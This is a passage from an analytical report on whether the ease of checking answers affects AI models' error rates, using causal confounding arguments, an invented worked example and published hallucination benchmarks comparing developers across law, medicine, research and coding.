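| Checkability → investment | Developers avoid fields in which grading answers is slow or expensive |
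| Checkability → oversight quality | Raters make fewer mistakes when answers are easy to check |
| Investment → oversight quality | Developers hire specialists, write answer keys and review the reviewers |
| Oversight quality → error | Training rewards fewer wrong answers |
| Investment → error | More and better training data teaches the model the field |
| Error in earlier models → investment | Developers spend money on known weaknesses |
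| Published text → error and investment | Models learn from text, and public material such as tested code gives developers cheap tasks |

Investment mediates the effect of checkability on error to the extent that developers invest less in a field because its outputs are hard to check. When the question is how oversight quality affects error, investment is a confound, because the same budget can pay for better judges and for training data that would reduce error even if oversight did not improve.

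### Why developers invest in some fields

The best evidence on developers' motives comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The founder of one supplier said that developers "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". The founder expected rapid growth in training on office work such as expense reports and customer records, which is both valuable and measurable.

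The fields that are easiest to check are not always the most valuable to customers. Mathematics is among the easiest subjects to check, yet one person thought that spending on it might be shrinking, and another said that maths tasks transfer less well to other abilities. Demand for coding tasks remained strong, and coding has a huge market. Value to customers therefore seems to affect investment independently of checkability, as Mercor's finding about occupations with large wage bills also suggests. These are the impressions of a few insiders, some of whom sell the tasks.

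There is less evidence that legal risk drives investment. OpenAI's work with physicians might reflect a fear of lawsuits, but concern for patients or the size of the health market would explain it equally well. Which motive is the real one doesn't matter for estimating checkability's effect, as long as it is unrelated to how easily raters can judge medical answers.

The case for an arrow from checkability to investment is partly theoretical. The AI researcher Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that how easily a model can be trained on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He calls a task verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is and if solutions can be ranked and checked quickly, accurately and many at a time. On this view, developers get less improvement for their money in fields that are hard to check, which gives them a reason to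 spend elsewhere.

Wei supports his law by noting that most benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them so far. He also says that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular. This weakens his argument, because if researchers rarely build or adopt such benchmarks, a list of solved benchmarks will consist mostly of easily checked ones whether or not checkability makes training easier.

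Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory around the same idea in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They divide work by whether people can measure it, and they compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verification depends on scarce human time. They argue that the first widely adopted AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check these in seconds.

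Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push companies into deploying AI even where nobody can afford to verify its work, so their theory does not imply that companies will stay out of fields that are hard to check. A developer might invest heavily in such a field because customers want the product. Their argument is more about where companies use AI than about where developers pay for training, and they model incentives rather than measure spending.

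If work in a field is hard to check, higher grading costs might lead a developer to spend more on that field but buy fewer training tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Suppose a developer bought 1,000 automatically graded programming tasks at $200 each and 150 legal tasks with expert rubrics at $2,000 each. It would spend $200,000 on programming and $300,000 on law, but the model would have far fewer legal tasks to learn from. Hard checking can also change the kind of training, since developers can have a model imitate good examples when they lack a reliable way to grade its own attempts.

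### How investment improves judgment

How easily answers can be checked depends partly on how much developers spend. Wei notes that an answer key or a good set of tests makes checking quick. Once one exists, raters with much less expertise can judge the answers.

Developers pay suppliers for experts' labour and for supervising it. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that managing them and controlling quality is the difficult part. Another described having a second specialist attempt a task without seeing the solution, to make sure the task was possible. All this spending improves oversight quality.

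### When errors attract investment

Doctors tend to give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so patients who receive a treatment may die more often than those who don't, even if it helps. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment is associated with the outcome. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* warns that observational studies in intensive care are at particular risk, since doctors there often base treatment on how ill a patient is.

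The same could happen when developers spend money on their models' weaknesses. Suppose a model gets 50% of answers wrong in one field and 20% in another. The developer puts eight units of investment into the worse field, and each unit lowers the error rate there by three percentage points. The next model gets 26% wrong in that field and still gets 20% wrong in the other. Someone who saw only the new model would find more errors in the field with more investment and might conclude that investment had raised the error rate.

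Barber and Denain found some evidence of this pattern for individual tasks. Developers may drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time and move on to harder ones. They also avoid tasks that the model almost never solves, because it has too few successes to learn from, and several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. Developers therefore put more effort into tasks with higher error rates, but only up to a point. It is less clear whether they divide money between whole fields in this way, although OpenAI directed its mental health training at conversations that earlier models had handled badly.

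*The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a guideline for research on medicines, notes that the size of this bias is hard to assess because it depends on what a doctor expected to happen to a patient. In AI, the private test results that persuaded a developer to invest correspond to the doctor's expectations. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* recommends measuring the severity of patients' disease where possible. A researcher studying AI would similarly need each field's error rate from before the developer invested in it.

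### The bias formula and an invented example

The effect of leaving investment out of a comparison has a simple formula. Let *J* measure checkability and *I* investment, and suppose that

error = *a* + *βJ* + *γI*

Here *β* is the change in error when *J* rises by one and investment stays the same, and *γ* is the change in error for each unit of investment. A researcher who has no figures for investment can only compare error with *J*, which gives

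naive slope = *β* + *γδ*

where *δ* is the average difference in investment between fields that differ by one in *J*. The bias is therefore *γδ*, or investment's effect multiplied by its association with checkability. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarise it as the confound's "impact times its imbalance".

Suppose that the percentage of wrong answers in a field is 40 − 5*J* − 3*I*, where *J* is 1 if ordinary raters can judge answers in the field and 0 if they can't, and *I* is developer investment in the field, in arbitrary units.

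| Field | *J* | *I* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| Mathematics | 1 | 6 | 17% |
| Law | 0 | 3 | 31% |
| History | 0 | 1 | 37% |

Average error is 14% in the two fields that raters can judge and 34% in the two that they can't. The first pair also received an average of seven units of investment, five more than the second. The naive slope is −5 + (−3 × 5) = −20, which matches the 20-point gap. The direct effect of raters' ability to judge accounts for 5 of those points, and the difference in investment accounts for the other 15.

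In medicine, *J* is 0 but the developer invests eight units, the same as in programming. The error is 16% in medicine and 11% in programming. With investment equal, the gap shrinks to 5 points, which is the direct effect of judging.

Unequal investment can also hide the harm from poor judging. If programming received only three units, its error would be 26%, 10 points higher than medicine's. Here *δ* is −5, so the naive slope is −5 + (−3 × −5) = 10. An observer would conclude that good raters make no difference or even increase error, although in the model they still remove 5 points. Confounding by indication could produce this result if poor judging led to many errors and developers responded to those errors by investing more.

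Medicine keeps a *J* of 0 however many physicians the developer hires, because ordinary raters still can't judge the answers. Any benefit from the physicians' judgment is therefore included in the three points of error that each unit of investment removes. If two of those three points came from better judging, then better judging would account for 16 of the 24 points by which investment lowered medical error. The 5-point gap measures the direct effect of a field's checkability, so it would be a mistake to take it as the full value of good oversight.

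### Total and direct effects

The calculation changes if law and history received so little investment because their answers are hard to check. Suppose developers would have given them five more units of investment if ordinary raters had been able to judge the answers. Making the answers easy to judge would then lower error by 5 points directly and by another 15 through the extra investment. The total effect is 20 points, the same as in the naive comparison, and adjusting for investment would wrongly leave out 15 of them.

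The figures in the table of fields would be the same in both cases. To tell which case is true, researchers need evidence about why developers invested as they did.

The truth could also lie in between. The general method is to multiply the effects along each path and add the products. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023) gives an example in which the direct effect is 0.35 and the indirect path has effects of 0.2 and 0.65, so the total is 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.48. In the invented fields, if hard checking caused two of the five missing units and small markets caused the other three, the total effect of checkability would be 5 + 3 × 2 = 11 points, and the remaining 9 points of the gap would be due to confounding.

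The effect someone needs to know depends on the decision they face. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) describes a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. To find out how much the drug helps when patients take aspirin as they usually would, researchers need its total effect. To decide whether doctors should encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment, they need the drug's direct effect with and without aspirin.

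| Question about the invented fields | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much higher is average error where raters can't judge? | 20 points |
| How much would error fall in law and history if raters could judge them and investment stayed the same? | 5 points |
| How much would error fall if developers invested five more units there and the fields remained hard to check? | 15 points |
| How much would error fall if raters could judge them and developers were free to respond? | 20 points if hard checking caused the whole shortfall, 5 if it caused none of it |

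A total effect estimated from today's fields may not hold in a future where every field is hard to check. Developers with limited budgets can now move money from law to programming, which is easier to check. If programming also became hard to check, this shift would offer no advantage, and developers might restore law's share of the money.

The example also assumes that investment works equally well everywhere. If Wei is right, it should work better where answers are easy to check. Suppose that each unit of investment removes three percentage points of error in checkable fields but only one in others. With two units, making a field checkable lowers its error from 38% to 29%, a direct effect of 9 points. With seven units, error falls from 33% to 14%, a direct effect of 19 points. No single number could describe the direct effect, so researchers would have to state the level of investment.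 Pearl makes this point with a patient for whom a drug works only in combination with aspirin.

Comparing fields with equal investment can create a new bias. Cinelli and colleagues show that this can happen when the supposed cause and an unmeasured factor both affect the variable being adjusted for, and the unmeasured factor also affects the outcome. Suppose developers invest heavily in fields that are easy to check or have plenty of published text. A heavily funded field that is hard to check will then usually have plenty of text, because otherwise it would not have attracted the money. If abundant medical text lowered error by 4 points, medicine would have an error rate of 12% and the gap with programming would be 1 point. Treating that gap as the direct effect of judging would miss most of the 5-point harm.

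### How strong a confound would have to be

Outsiders don't know how much developers invest in each field, so they cannot calculate the bias directly. They can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong an unmeasured confound would have to be to overturn a result. Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate it with a study of attacks on villages in Darfur, Sudan. On an index of support for peace from 0 to 1, people injured in the attacks scored 0.097 higher than comparable people who were not. A critic might suspect that people in the centre of a village were more likely to be injured and already held different views. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the score by about 0.4 to explain the whole result. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest that one could argue against such a large difference because the villages are small and fairly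 uniform.

Suppose a researcher studying the invented fields knew only that the gap was 20 points and that investment differed by five units. Each unit would have to remove 4 points of error to explain the entire gap. A researcher who thought each unit removed 2 points would attribute 10 points to investment and leave 10 for checkability. People who disagree about oversight could then argue about how much investment reduces error, and training experiments provide some evidence on that question.

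Real investment has no natural unit, since researchers could count dollars, tasks or hours of expert work. Cinelli and Hazlett avoid this problem by measuring a confound's strength as the share of variation that it explains. Their robustness value is the share that it would have to explain, both of the supposed cause and of the remaining variation in the outcome, to reduce the estimated effect to zero:

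*RV* = ½ (√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²), where *f* = |*t*| / √*df*

Here *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, and *df* is the number of observations minus the number of coefficients in the equation. For the four original fields, *t* is 4.71 and *df* is 2, so *f* is 3.33 and the robustness value is 0.92. A confound that explained less than 92% of each kind of variation could not eliminate the gap.

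In the example, investment accounts for three quarters of the gap despite the high robustness value. It explains 86% of the variation in *J* and all the variation in error that *J* leaves unexplained. A confound that strong would be far-fetched in most research, but it is more plausible in AI training because developers may choose fields partly by how easily they can check the answers. Even when a high robustness value rules out a confound that eliminates the whole effect, a slightly weaker one can still remove most of it.

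*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that sensitivity analysis usually requires direct judgments about how large biases could plausibly be. Researchers can make those judgments less arbitrary by comparing the suspected confound with a variable they have measured. In the Darfur study, that variable could be gender, because attackers singled out women for sexual violence but had almost no information about whom else to target. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that informal versions of this comparison can mislead, and offer a formal method.

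### The small number of fields

Four fields are very few for any statistical analysis. In the example, the *t* value of 4.71 only just exceeds 4.30, the conventional threshold for statistical significance with two degrees of freedom. Adding investment to the equation would leave one degree of freedom and raise the threshold to 12.7. When Cinelli and Hazlett's method also accounts for sampling error, the robustness value falls from 92% to zero.

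Asking thousands more questions in each field would measure its error rate more precisely but wouldn't solve this, because evaluators would still have only two fields that raters can judge and two that they can't. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts sensitivity analysis to causes that vary between groups instead of individuals, using the average outcome in each group.

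Dividing law into contract law, tax law and family law would produce more rows, but these would often share the same suppliers, raters and training data. Dividing a field by how easily answers can be checked would be more useful, for example by separating questions about the fee for filing a lawsuit from predictions of how the case will end. Even then, spillovers would keep the rows from being fully independent.

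Comparing more fields would reduce sampling error but not confounding. Cinelli and Hazlett emphasise that robustness to confounding does not depend on sample size. If developers always invested more in checkable fields, a comparison of 200 fields would give a precise but biased estimate of the effect of oversight.

### Published text as a further cause

A model also learns about a field from what people have published on it. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models for academic references in four fields, then looked up 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases. He counted a citation as hallucinated if its title, authors and year did not match a database record closely enough. The rate was 26.6% in AI and language processing, 39.4% in biomedical research, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering.

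Raters can use much the same method in all four fields to check whether a paper exists, so differences in human judgment probably don't explain this range. Naser attributes the range to the training data. AI research is widely available on the open internet, whereas structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals with fewer readers.

Of the citations counted as fabricated, Naser classed 58.3% as probably real papers that had narrowly missed his threshold and another 31% as corrupted versions of real titles. Only 6.0% had no detectable resemblance to a known publication. Another model searched the web for a sample of 75 near matches and judged 71 to be genuine. If all the near matches count as real, the overall fabrication rate falls from 41.7% to 17.4%. Naser recalculated the rate this way for each model but not for each field, so the true differences between fields are uncertain.

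The databases may also have contributed to the ranking. Naser included Semantic Scholar partly for its coverage of computer science and biomedicine, the two fields where he found the lowest rates. Real papers in structural engineering may have been harder to match.

A better test of the explanation compares requests within the same fields. The models' hallucination rate was 74.1% when Naser asked for recent papers and 55.0% for foundational ones. All ten models did worse on recent papers, about which less text would have been available during training. Both rates are higher than any field's average, presumably because the averages include prompts that listed papers for the model to choose from. Naser also cites an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar mental disorders.

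Naser did not measure how much text on each field the models had seen. AI developers may also have worked harder on AI research than on structural engineering, in which case investment would explain part of the difference. The supply of published text cannot explain why rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, since the same literature was available to both developers. The study covered smaller commercial models without web search, so its rates do not apply to systems that look up references before citing them.

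Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, provides a mathematical account of how coverage could affect error. He imagines tasks along a line, with a model that knows the answers at scattered points and estimates the ones between them. For a task at position *x* between known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

In Gans's model, the variance of the error halfway between two known points is 0.5 when the points are two units apart and 2 when they are eight units apart. Gans attributes dense coverage to training data in general, and also to fine-tuning and document retrieval. A developer can therefore add known points by paying specialists, and an observer who sees low error cannot tell whether the points came from published text or from investment.

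The amount of published text could explain even the 5 points that investment leaves unexplained in the invented example. Suppose that programming and mathematics have more published text than law and history, that this text lowers their error by 5 points, and that good raters have no direct effect. The four error rates would be the same as before. To separate the two effects, researchers need fields where the amount of text and the ease of judging answers do not go together. For example, a small town's parking rules are easy to check but have little written about them, while many historical questions have an enormous literature but few raters who could judge the answers.

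## Comparing developers and model versions within one field

Laypeople find a legal answer equally hard to judge whether it came from OpenAI's model or Anthropic's. Both companies have access to much the same published law, but they probably spend different amounts on legal training. If one company's model makes fewer legal errors, the difference can't be due to something about law that affects both equally, so comparing developers within a field removes much of what confounds a comparison between fields.

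### What cancels out

One such comparison is not enough, because a developer may simply have a better model in every field. A statistical model can allow for this:

error = *a*(field) + *b*(developer) + *γI*(field, developer) + *e*

Here *a* covers everything about a field that affects all developers equally, such as its checkability, the supply of published text and the difficulty of the test questions. *b* covers everything that helps or hurts a developer equally in every field. *I* is the developer's investment in the field, *γ* is again the effect of each unit of investment, and *e* is everything else. Statisticians call *a* and *b* fixed effects.

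In the invented example of the causal model, each unit of investment lowered error by 3 points, and raters' ability to judge programming lowered it by another 5. Suppose Developer A made the AI model in that example, and Developer B's model has 4 points less error in every field for the same investment.

| Field | Developer A | Developer B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 31% (3 units) | 21% (5 units) | 10 points |
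| Programming | 11% (8 units) | 13% (6 units) | −2 points |

Subtracting B's error from A's within each row removes *a*, including the 5 points from easier judging. Subtracting the programming difference from the law difference then removes B's general advantage and leaves 10 − (−2) = 12 points. A's investment relative to B's is four units lower in law than in programming, since (3 − 5) − (8 − 6) = −4. Dividing 12 by −4 gives the correct effect of investment, −3 points per unit.

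Researchers can also compare two versions of one developer's model, using an approach called difference-in-differences. If error falls by 12 points between versions in a field that received new investment and by 5 points in one that did not, they attribute the extra 7 points to the investment.

Since checkability cancels out, the method cannot measure its effect on error, but it can help to estimate *γ*, which the bias formula needs. Developers' raters also differ, and if B hired property lawyers and A hired students, oversight quality would differ within law and no subtraction would remove that difference. The method captures everything a developer did differently in one field, including its raters, safety rules and training data, so it cannot isolate investment. Checkability also cancels only if it affects every developer equally. Difficulty in checking answers may increase error more for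 a company that relies on lay ratings than for one that pays for answer keys.

*Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) fits this kind of statistical model to test results on teaching, diet and caregiving. When the statistical model had one term for each field and one for each AI model, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.8 times as high in caregiving as in teaching, probably because the caregiving questions were easier. The fit was far better when each AI model could have its own strengths and weaknesses by field. Developer investment might explain these strengths and weaknesses, but the study did not measure investment, so it could not test this.

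Recent models also have different strengths. In *OmniaBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 58.5% of tasks overall and the open model GLM-5.2 completed 56.8%. On one group of tasks, Claude led by 3.4 points, twice its overall lead, and the ranking of models changed further in narrower areas.

### Law and coding in HalluHard

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models on legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions, and a language model playing the user asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested models had to cite a source for every factual claim.

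For law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions per field and sampled up to five claims from each response. An automatic judge looked for each cited source online, reading the full text where it could. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist, the citation details were wrong or the source did not fully support the claim. In coding, they used all 200 opening questions and had the judge look for packages, functions or installation commands that did not exist.

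The table gives hallucination rates for some of the models they tested. "Thinking" marks the reasoning versions.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
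| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |

A true medical claim could still fail because the cited guideline did not contain it, so a rate of 74% in medicine does not mean that 74% of the claims were false. Fan and colleagues report two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. GPT-5.2-thinking cited a missing or misidentified source for 28.1% of those claims, but 73.8% lacked full support in the source.

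GPT-5.2-thinking did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on law (33.5% versus 44.8%) but worse on coding (32.2% versus 25.7%). A general advantage of the same size in every field could not produce both results. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had invested relatively more in law and Anthropic in coding, which would fit Kourabi and Patel's report that Anthropic still bought training environments mainly for programming.

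The results with web search cast doubt on that conclusion. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse than Opus 4.5 on law (35.6% to 33.0%) and much better on coding (15.8% to 29.0%). Each company's past investments in law and coding were the same with or without search, yet turning search on moved each model's relative strength to the other field. How well a model searches and which sources it chooses can therefore outweigh what its developer taught it about a field.

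Thinking also affects the comparison. Without it, GPT-5.2's legal rate was 46.4%, slightly worse than Opus 4.5's. With it, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at the lowest level, 33.5% at the default medium level and 25.7% at the highest, while Opus 4.5's stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three. OpenAI's lead in law thus came from how the models responded to extra reasoning. That difference might reflect legal training but could equally reflect general training in how to use reasoning.

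Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had almost identical rates in three of the four fields, with gaps of 1.2 points in law, 0.1 in research and 0.3 in medicine. Either Anthropic and Google made similarly effective investments in those fields, or differences in their investment barely affected the results of this test.

Chance is a smaller problem for the law comparison than for the coding comparison. If all the responses were independent, the 6.5-point gap in coding would have a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. But three responses came from each conversation, so the real margin could be wider.

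The judge was an OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini. Its decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched those of human annotators 88% of the time on research questions, and a reviewer agreed with 86% of its legal decisions. Any leniency towards other OpenAI models would cancel out only if it were equal in every field.

### What counts as an error in law

The choice of which legal errors to count can also change how developers rank. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) tested four models on 510 contracts. Among the clauses the models correctly detected, Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate of content errors, at 50.9%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 51.8%. When the researchers also counted fabrications, GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 62.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, at 65.5%. A report could therefore rank either Google or OpenAI higher in law depending on which errors it counted, with no change in either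 company's training.

A model's hallucination rate also depends on which authorities it cites. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that models hallucinated in 66.9% of mentions of precedents but only 14.8% of mentions of statutes. At those rates, a model that cited equal numbers of each would have an overall rate of 41%, while one that cited precedents only a fifth of the time would have a rate of 25%. An observer might credit the second model's developer with better legal training even though the two models were equally accurate on each type of authority.

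Something similar might have affected HalluHard. In the legal tests, Opus 4.5 cited 1,073 different authorities and GPT-5.2-thinking cited 882, although the two models made almost the same number of claims. If Opus cited more obscure cases, its task was harder.

### Rates per claim and per response

The coding column gives the share of responses with at least one hallucination, whereas the other columns give the share of claims that are hallucinated. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), an evaluation of legal AI systems that retrieve documents before answering, reports both measures and calls them frequency and density. Fan and colleagues judged whole responses in coding because a judge who sees only a single function call may mistake a function defined elsewhere in the program for an invented one.

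If a response contains *n* claims, each with an independent probability *p* of being wrong, the chance that it contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

GPT-5.2-thinking's published hallucination rates in law and coding are almost equal, at 33.5% and 32.2%. But with five claims per response and an independent 33.5% chance of error in each, 87% of legal responses would contain a hallucination. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower that figure, but law would probably still look much worse than coding if Fan and colleagues had scored both by response.

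This mismatch does not change which model leads within law or within coding, but it makes the two gaps hard to combine. GPT-5.2-thinking leads by 11.3 points in law and trails by 6.5 points in coding. If a lead counts as negative, subtracting the coding gap from the law gap gives −11.3 − 6.5 = −17.8 points, but part of that figure refers to claims and part to whole responses.

Even within coding, a longer response has more chances to contain an error, as with Churilov's package names. If every function call, import or installation command had the same independent chance of being wrong, GPT-5.2-thinking's programs would need only 31% more of them than Opus 4.5's to produce the 6.5-point gap. Two of the models in Churilov's study differed by more than that.

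### Before and after GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December. To see whether OpenAI's spending on health reduced medical errors, one might compare improvement in medicine with improvement in other fields. The table shows how much HalluHard's rates fell between the two versions, with and without thinking.

| Field | Without thinking: points | Proportion | Odds | With thinking: points | Proportion | Odds |
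|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 6.4 | 12% | 23% | 13.4 | 29% | 43% |
| Research | 11.7 | 13% | 62% | 12.0 | 14% | 56% |
| Medicine | 20.1 | 22% | 79% | 9.8 | 12% | 45% |
| Coding | 13.5 | 27% | 42% | 9.0 | 22% | 32% |

The odds are the ratio of hallucinated to non-hallucinated claims, or responses in coding. For models without thinking, the odds in medicine fell from about 12.9 to 2.7 as the hallucination rate fell from 92.8% to 72.7%.

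Without thinking, medicine improved the most in points. Difference-in-differences with law as the comparison field gives medicine an extra improvement of 20.1 − 6.4 = 13.7 points, which could look like the benefit of OpenAI's work with physicians. With thinking, the same calculation gives 9.8 − 13.4 = −3.6 points, so medicine improved less than law.

Which field improved most also depends on the scale, and any of the four can come first under some combination of setting and scale. Without thinking, coding improved most in proportion to where it started, with its rate falling by 27% and medicine's by 22%. With thinking, law improved most in both points and proportion, but research improved most in odds.

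Difference-in-differences assumes that the two fields would have improved equally if neither had received extra investment. But when fields start at different levels, an equal proportional improvement is unequal in percentage points. If general progress removed a tenth of the hallucinations in every field, GPT-5's rate would fall by 9.3 points in medicine and 5.3 in law. Someone comparing points would see an extra 4-point improvement in medicine without any extra investment there.

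Even if everyone agreed on a setting and a scale, the comparison would be weak evidence about health investment. OpenAI was already working with physicians before it released GPT-5, so the older version had also benefited. Outsiders would need to know how much more OpenAI invested in health than in law between the two versions, and they do not. OpenAI also changed other things. GPT-5.2's training data ran to the end of August 2025, 11 months later than GPT-5's, and any change to the data or training could have affected some fields more than others.

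HalluHard may also measure the wrong outcome for judging OpenAI's investment in health. It tests whether a model can cite guidelines that support its exact words, whereas physicians helped OpenAI judge whether health conversations were accurate, safe and useful. Better medical advice need not lead to better citations. Given these choices, the comparison supports no conclusion about health investment, not even that it had no effect.

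A more convincing comparison would set the scale and thinking level before anyone saw the results. It would also use several earlier model versions to check whether medicine and the comparison fields had been improving in parallel, and would need a date when investment in one field rose sharply.

### Common and rare knowledge

HalluHard's coding results allow a comparison between programming languages in which code is equally easy to check. Fan and colleagues tested four languages, including Python, which is very popular, and Elixir, which is much less common. In both Python and Elixir, a person can find out whether a function exists by running the code or reading the documentation.

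| Model | Python | Elixir | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 48.7% | 82.7% | 34.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 28.7% | 62.0% | 33.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 44.0% | 21.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.0% | 23.3% | 3.3 points |

Weak human judgment probably doesn't explain DeepSeek-Chat's 34-point gap. Fan and colleagues suggest that models hallucinate more when knowledge is rare, but Opus 4.5 had almost no gap, although Elixir is no more common for Anthropic than for DeepSeek. The two gaps differ by about 31 points because of something about the developers or their models, since chance would explain far less with 150 responses per language. The cause might be targeted training in less common languages, a larger model or better general reasoning. GPT-5's gap shrank from 33.3 to 14.0 points with thinking, partly because its Python rate rose.

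Fan and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with 350 short questions on arts, geography, history, research and science. In arts and research, they used the same templates to ask about obscure real items and invented ones, such as a paper with only a few citations and a paper that didn't exist. Models were more likely to make something up about the obscure items and more likely to abstain on the invented ones, possibly because having a little knowledge makes a model more likely to guess.

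They found no clear dependence on the field. This supports the view that some of the large gaps in the main test were caused by differences in how obscure the questions were, rather than by the fields themselves. For example, half of the main test's research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations, while many of its legal questions resembled bar exam questions.

The short test cannot settle the matter because it left out law, medicine and coding, where differences in investment are best documented. It also had only 50 questions per group. If a model hallucinated on about half of them, the rates for two groups would need to differ by about 20 percentage points before the gap was clearly larger than chance. The shared templates make obscure and invented items comparable within arts or research, but a question about a painting may still differ in difficulty from one about a mountain.

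### Which developer leads in each field

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, covers more of the fields in which developers invest. Its 6,000 short factual questions span 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers put them to 36 models, which had no search or other tools, and told each model that it was better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer.

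The Omniscience Index is

100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partly correct ones, *i* incorrect ones and *a* questions on which the model abstained. A model scores 100 if it gets everything right, −100 if it gets everything wrong, and 0 if its correct and incorrect answers are equal in number. It would also score 0 by answering nothing, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models.

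Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first in three of the six fields, namely law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first in business, and xAI's Grok 4 came first in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall index, 4.8, with 36% of its answers correct. GPT-5 got 39% right at its high reasoning setting but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, which implies an index of about −10. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's position mainly to a low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's mainly to a higher share of correct answers. This pattern might reflect different investments, but other explanations are possible.

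Differences in how often models guess can change which model leads from one field to another, even if no developer has favoured any field. Suppose that in every field, Model B answers ten more questions out of 100 correctly than Model A. Of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, A gets half wrong and abstains on the rest, while B gets 80% wrong and abstains on the rest.

| Field | Model A: correct, wrong | A's index | Model B: correct, wrong | B's index |
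|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 60, 20 | 40 | 70, 24 | 46 |
| Obscure facts | 20, 40 | −20 | 30, 56 | −26 |

B leads in the field of well-known facts and A leads in the field of obscure ones. Neither model has special knowledge of either field, and each has the same tendency to guess in both. A's caution matters more in the obscure field because there are more questions there that it can't answer.

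Grok 4's lead in health is weak evidence against the value of OpenAI's work with physicians. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters, and Artificial Analysis suggested its size might explain how many facts it could recall. The index also scores short answers about obscure medical facts, which is very different from what OpenAI's physicians were judging.

Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write and filter the questions, and they acknowledge that this could favour or disadvantage OpenAI's models. They published the scores by field only as colours, scaled from the worst to the best model in each field, so readers can see which model came first but cannot compare the size of a developer's lead in law with its lead in health.

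Newer models have changed the overall ranking several times. In an April 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. By September, GPT-6 Astra led its results with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the October figures aren't comparable with earlier ones. It still shows scores by field as colours without numbers, so outsiders can't calculate how the gaps between developers vary by field. Some of the Claude results include answers from a fallback model.

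HalluHard's published comparison stops with models from 2025. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 have since had several successors, which may not have the same strengths in law and coding.

### A comparison with known extra training

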